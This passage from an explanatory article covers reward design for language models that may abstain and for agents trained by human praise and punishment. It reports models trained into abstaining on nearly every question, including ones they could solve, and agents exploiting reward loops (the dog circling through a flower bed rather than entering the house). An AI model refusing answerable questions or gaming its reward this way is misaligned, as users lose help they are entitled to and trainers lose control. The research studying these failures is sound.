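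A large penalty can have the opposite problem once the model rarely answers. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers groups with a single answer among abstentions. In a group of eight, that answer gets +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty, so the threshold for answering moves to 50%. If the model is right 60% of the time, training makes answering more likely, even though with a penalty of 9 each answer loses 3 points on average.

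Adjusting the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of the question also lowers the advantage of a correct answer on hard questions. *TIAR* (2026) examines a reward of $1 - 2\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the estimated chance of a correct answer. Abstaining then earns more on hard questions, which raises the group's mean reward. In a group with one correct answer, five errors and two abstentions, the correct answer has an advantage of +2.12 if abstaining earns 0, but only +1.47 if $\hat p$ is 0.125 and abstaining earns 0.75. In an early comparison, after 20 training steps, the adjusted reward lowered accuracy by 0.76%.

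### Sliding into silence

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding correct answers with +1, abstentions with 0 and errors with −1 can lead a model to stop answering altogether. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Early in training, groups with errors and abstentions but no correct answer outnumbered the other groups that affect abstaining. These groups make abstentions more likely because 0 is the highest reward in them. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained every time. Every response in a group then earned the same reward, so the model couldn't recover.

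Their remedy makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other responses in the group. If at least one answer is correct, the question counts as within the model's knowledge, and abstentions get −1, the same as errors. If none is correct, abstentions get +1 and errors get −1.

This rule also sets a threshold for answering, but the designer doesn't choose it directly. Suppose the other seven members of a group of eight all attempt an answer, each with a chance $p$ of being right. An abstention then earns +1 with probability $(1-p)^7$, while an attempt earns +1 with probability $p$. Before normalisation, answering has the higher expected reward if $p$ is above about 20%, so the rule encourages much riskier answers than rewards of +1, 0 and −1, which set the threshold at 50%.

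Training also has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use this rule and the other half give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A group of errors and abstentions has no effect under the second reward, which leaves the model time to improve its answers. The second stage uses the new rule for all questions. On Natural Questions, the results for Llama were:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
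|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 12.6 |
| +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% | 19.2 |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |

Compared with the untrained model, KARL cut errors by 38.6 percentage points, or about 70%, and raised accuracy by 4 points. The mixture in the first stage mattered. With the new rule alone, accuracy was only 36.0%. When the first stage used only rewards of 1 and 0, the model stopped abstaining, and it never started again in the second stage because it produced no abstentions for the new rule to reward.

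Whether KARL is better than the three fixed rewards depends on how much a wrong answer counts against the model. On the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave 26.3% correct and 24.2% wrong answers after KARL, against 11.9% and 5.1% with the fixed rewards. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct answer adds, the fixed rewards score higher, 6.8 to 2.1. Gao and colleagues prefer KARL here because their own reliability measure gives 0 to a model that always abstains, and KARL scores 51.3 on it against 26.0 for the fixed rewards. KARL would also score higher under the simple scoring if a wrong answer subtracted less than about three quarters of what a correct answer adds.

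### From no abstentions to nothing else

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining on two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B. The questions came from Indian medical entrance exams. Each had four options, to which they added "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 and an error −1:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite: correct, wrong, abstained | Qwen: correct, wrong, abstained |
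|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1%, 50.8%, 0% | 60.6%, 39.3%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4%, 46.4%, 7% | 60.0%, 33.3%, 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15%, 6%, 78% | 55.7%, 27.0%, 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48.0%, 10.3%, 41% |

A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so with a reward of −0.5 even a model that knows nothing has no reason to abstain, and neither model abstained. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be due to chance.

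Granite abstained on every question at +0.3, and it had little to gain from answering. Abstaining every time earns an average of 0.3, while the Granite model from the row above, which answered about a fifth of the questions, would have averaged about 0.32 under this reward. Qwen had more to gain from answering because it was right more often, and it averaged about 0.5.

Results on MATH, where the model has to write its own answer, are harder to defend. Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of these problems, and a reward of −0.25 for abstaining left it at 0% because there was almost nothing to reinforce. Jha and colleagues then added a step before reinforcement learning, training the model to say "I don't know" on problems it had got wrong. With the same reward of −0.25, it now abstained on 81.2% of problems and solved only 8.6%, compared with 66% without the added step. It was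 too cautious even by the standard of its own reward, averaging about −0.22 when the untrained model would have earned −0.08.

### Objections to penalising errors

A reward for abstaining can only help if something in the model indicates when an answer is likely to be wrong. *Incentives or Ontology* (2025) argues that language models have no means of detecting that an answer is ungrounded. According to the paper, "I don't know" is therefore another phrase that a model learns to produce in certain contexts, and benchmarks that reward abstaining can't remove the source of hallucinations.

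The CRAG results don't support the strongest version of this claim, because the abstentions added by the third reward fell mostly on questions the model would have got wrong. With retrieval, the model trained on two rewards answered 60.3% of questions correctly. If the third reward had made it abstain at random, about 60% of the new abstentions would have replaced correct answers, but the net figure was about 16%. The ability to abstain selectively is limited, though. All the search models that Yang and colleagues tested in their initial comparison abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available.

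Che and colleagues accept the threshold for an ideal agent but object to using it in training. Suppose the penalty is 9 and a model is right on 95% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones. Answering earns 0.5 on average on an easy question and −6 on a hard one, so the model should answer only the easy ones. But all its answers depend on the same network, and training may mainly change a general tendency to abstain. If both kinds of question are equally common, answering loses 2.75 on average, so that tendency grows and the model stops answering the easy questions too. Its average reward rises from −2.75 towards 0 as this happens, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

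Che and colleagues showed that when the model rarely answers, the reward has little effect, and so does the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Both effects contain the factor $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers once in 100 attempts. The reward can eventually teach the model to answer easy questions again, but this may take an extremely long time.

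In the paper's experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. A larger model later began to answer again, but this result comes from a single run. The proofs use simplified models, and the paper acknowledges that an ordinary language model doesn't meet all the assumptions.

They propose that the model should always answer during training and also report its confidence $c$, a number between 0 and 1. It earns a reward for being correct, plus a score for the confidence:

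$$1 - (Y - c)^2$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. If it reports 0.7, its expected score is 1 − (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49) = 0.79. Reporting 1 would give 0.70 and reporting 0.5 would give 0.75, so it does best by reporting its actual chance of being right. The operator sets the confidence threshold after training and replaces any answer below it with "I don't know". The same model could be used in a medical service that requires 90% confidence and a quiz game that requires 50%.

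## Praise, punishment and silence from human trainers

A person watching the agent can supply the reward live instead of having a program calculate it, for example by pressing one key for +1 and another for −1. This lets people who cannot write a reward function teach a robot. But people react roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, and they give many actions no feedback. They also don't usually think of their praise as something the agent will add up and try to maximize.

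### More praise than blame

Trainers tend to praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which people taught an agent a simulated cooking task. In the first quarter of training, when the agent generally performed worst, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive rewards than negative ones. Across all of training, 69.8% of the rewards were positive.

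Knox and Stone found the same bias among 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or drive the car out of the valley. Forty-five of them gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents cleared fewer than ten lines per game, yet their trainers mostly praised them.

These 46 people used TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. TAMER learns to predict the trainer's reward for each action in each state, and the agent picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Because trainers take time to react, TAMER divides the reward from each key press among the agent's most recent actions. The agent doesn't count future rewards, so its discount factor is 0.

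### The dog that never goes indoors

An agent with a higher discount factor can exploit this generosity. Suppose an owner wants a dog to follow a four-step path into a house, and gives +0.5 for each of the first three steps and +1 for entering. After the third step, the dog could instead turn back through a flower bed. It would get two scoldings of −0.5, then +0.5 for leaving the flower bed at the start of the path and +0.5 for repeating each of the three steps. This lap earns the dog a total of +1 and returns it to the door, where it can still go in or start another lap.

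| Discount factor | Value of entering the house | Value of circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | −0.26 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 16.0 |

With a discount factor of 0, the dog compares only +1 for the door with −0.5 for the flower bed, so it goes through the door. With a discount factor of 0.99, it should never go through the door, because it can collect more reward by circling. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle had circled for the same reason. They could correct their reward formula, but a trainer would have to keep track of the total reward for every possible loop.

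Knox and Stone tested this on a grid of 30 squares where the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Each of 42 people trained an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Agents with higher discount factors reached the goal less often. Knox and Stone then used each person's rewards to check whether the grid contained a loop with a positive total reward, and 35 of the 42 grids did. Half of the people who gave more punishment than praise still created such a loop.

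The trainers adjusted their rewards to the agent's behaviour. With a discount factor of 0, all of them gave more positive reward than negative, but with 0.99 or 1, most gave more negative than positive. One trainer (at 0.9) reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. So the bias toward positive reward isn't a fixed human trait, and it can disappear when praise makes the agent perform worse.

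Giving only negative rewards would remove the loops, but it would also make any ending attractive, including a bad one like the pit near the robot. Treating each reward as a judgement of the last action avoids both problems. But the trainer then has to teach every step, because the agent learns what to do but not where it is supposed to go.

Knox and Stone found that they could keep a high discount factor by making the task continuous. When the agent reached the goal, it returned to the start and could keep earning praise. For the dog, entering the house would then earn 2.5 every four steps, or about 0.63 per step, while circling through the flower bed would earn 1 every six steps, or about 0.17 per step.

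In this version, agents with a discount factor of 0.99 learned as well as those with lower ones, and they seemed to learn more about the goal. Knox and Stone tested the agents that had learned the route by blocking it near the end. Nine of the 19 agents trained at 0.99 found another way to the goal, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values.

The agent in this experiment could recalculate the value of every square many times per step, which is impossible in a large task. A second agent, which planned mostly from its current square, took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for the first agent. Knox and Stone suspect that praise again caused the delay by making the starting estimates of 0 pessimistic, which kept the second agent near familiar squares.

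### What silence means

A trainer who says nothing may be satisfied, disappointed or distracted. Cobot, a chat program that Isbell and colleagues built in the early 2000s, learned from its users' feedback and counted silence as a reward of 0. If an agent counts silence as 0 and averages its rewards, one +1 followed by three silences comes to 0.25, even if the trainer stopped praising only because the agent had learned the task. TAMER avoids this problem by ignoring silence, so it can't learn from a silence that signals satisfaction or disappointment.

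Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, showed that silence can carry information if the program knows the trainer's habits. In their experiments, a virtual dog stood in the middle of the screen while rats approached from 12 points around the edge. The trainer had to teach it to run towards each rat, and could reward it, punish it or do nothing. Loftin and colleagues sorted 227 training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the right moves and more than half of the wrong ones:

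| Habit | Usual response to a right move | Usual response to a wrong move | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Praise | Punishment | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Praise | Silence | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 |

Many of these volunteers came from dog-training groups, where praising good behaviour and ignoring mistakes is a common method. Among paid online workers who trained the same dog, 85% of sessions were balanced and 14% reward-focused. Punishment-focused trainers were rare in both groups.

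Loftin and colleagues describe a habit with two numbers. The trainer stays silent with probability $\mu^+$ after a move that looks right and $\mu^-$ after one that looks wrong, and misjudges a move with probability $\varepsilon$. The chances of silence are then

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

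Suppose the dog has four possible moves, all equally likely to be right, so each has a 25% chance. It tries one and the trainer does nothing. With an error rate of 5%, the chance that the move was right becomes:

| Habit | $\mu^+$ | $\mu^-$ | Silence if right | Silence if wrong | Chance that the move was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% | 5% |
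| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% | 67% |

Praise would raise the chance to 86% and punishment would lower it to 2%, whatever the habit. Only the meaning of silence changes.

The program usually has to work out the habit during training. Suppose praise and punishment have already shown which way the dog should run when a rat comes from the left. If the trainer praised nine of ten right moves there and ignored eight of ten wrong ones, silence probably means disapproval for the other rats too. The algorithm, called I-SABL, starts with a guess about the right moves and uses the record to estimate how likely each possible habit is. It then revises its guess and repeats this until the guess stops changing. For each rat, it picks the move with the highest score:

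$$\alpha\,(\text{praises}-\text{punishments}) + \beta\,(\text{silences})$$

The weight $\alpha$ is positive, and the sign of $\beta$ depends on the trainer's habit. If the program were certain that the trainer was reward-focused, the numbers in the table would give $\alpha = \ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ and $\beta = \ln(0.14/0.86) = -1.82$. Each silence would then count about 0.6 times as much as a punishment. If the program were certain that the trainer was punishment-focused, each silence would count about 0.6 times as much as praise.

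In a study with volunteers, the dog learned the right move for all 12 starting points in 50% of sessions with I-SABL. With a version that assumed a balanced trainer, and therefore ignored silence, it did so in 23%. Most trainers in this study were reward-focused, which is the case where I-SABL could help most. In an earlier study with more balanced trainers, the version that ignored silence reached 53%, against 17% and 19% for two methods that treated feedback as numbers and averaged it.

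Making a wrong assumption about how a trainer uses silence can be worse than making no assumption. When Loftin and colleagues simulated a reward-focused trainer on a larger grid, a program designed for a punishment-focused trainer treated silence after mistakes as approval and failed to learn the task in most runs. Trainers can also change their habits. One volunteer ignored mistakes while the dog was new to the task and punished them later, so silence gradually stopped meaning disapproval. I-SABL does not model such changes.

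### Praise for getting better

Trainers also judge the same action differently depending on the agent's earlier behaviour. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Each worker saw one of three dogs in the first two runs. The "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, the "alright" dog detoured around them, and the "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third run, every dog took the detour.

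MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback for the first step of that run, on a scale from −50 to 50. They argue that such feedback resembles an advantage, with the agent's current policy as the baseline. To see what this predicts, suppose the three routes are worth 2, 5 and 8:

| Earlier behaviour | Advantage of the detour | Average feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 5 − 2 = +3 | +9.8 |
| Alright | 5 − 5 = 0 | −18.3 |
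| Good | 5 − 8 = −3 | −10.8 |

The sign of the feedback depended on the dog's past. But the match is incomplete, because a dog that repeated its usual detour got the most negative average feedback when it should have received about 0. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. The trainers may have been comparing the dog with the behaviour they wanted as well as with its past.

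COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses the trainer's numerical feedback directly as the advantage in a policy-gradient update. Silence counts as zero and leaves the policy unchanged, so the trainer can stop praising once the agent has learned a behaviour. However, COACH would not treat a reward-focused trainer's silence as disapproval.

TAMER can have trouble when praise fades, because it treats each reward as a sample of the action's value. MacGlashan and colleagues taught a small wheeled robot to stay still near a ball by giving many quick rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. If its estimates were 4 for staying and 3 for driving, a reward of 1 for staying would produce an error of −3, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the estimate for staying would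 fall to 2.5, below the estimate for driving. With COACH, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely.

The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simple ones but failed to learn the two that the trainer built up from smaller parts. The trainer was a member of the research team and knew how COACH worked, so this is more a demonstration than a measurement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to agents that learn from the raw images of the game Minecraft.

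### Feedback as a message

Trainers might create loops because they mean their praise as "that was right", and expect the learner to understand it that way, rather than as something to collect. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, using a task much like the dog and the flower bed. They told 39 people that they would help train 24 dogs to reach a house by staying on a path and out of a garden. Each dog made one move, and together the 24 moves covered every possible step on the grid. After each move, the participant responded on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats), with "doing nothing" in the middle.

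Ho and colleagues then added up the responses for a six-step loop along the path and back through the garden. The average total was +1.20, and it was positive for 36 of the 39 people. A dog that wanted as many treats as possible would have kept going around the loop. Most participants thought that dogs take the future into account, since 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. Only one person gave feedback that suited a reward-maximising dog.

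This experiment alone doesn't prove that people mean their feedback as a message. Someone who intended it as an incentive might overlook the loop, especially when a different dog makes each move. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days, and on the last day it walked the whole loop in front of them. The average total fell to +0.67, and 24 of the 37 people had a positive total, so some trainers may have noticed the problem or begun to reduce their praise.

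A larger study by the same group, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), therefore let participants teach programs that actually learned from the feedback. Some programs maximised reward, while others treated feedback as evidence about what the teacher wanted. Across all the experiments, participants showed a strong bias towards using feedback to communicate.

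People who are punished seem to expect this too. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates disapproval.
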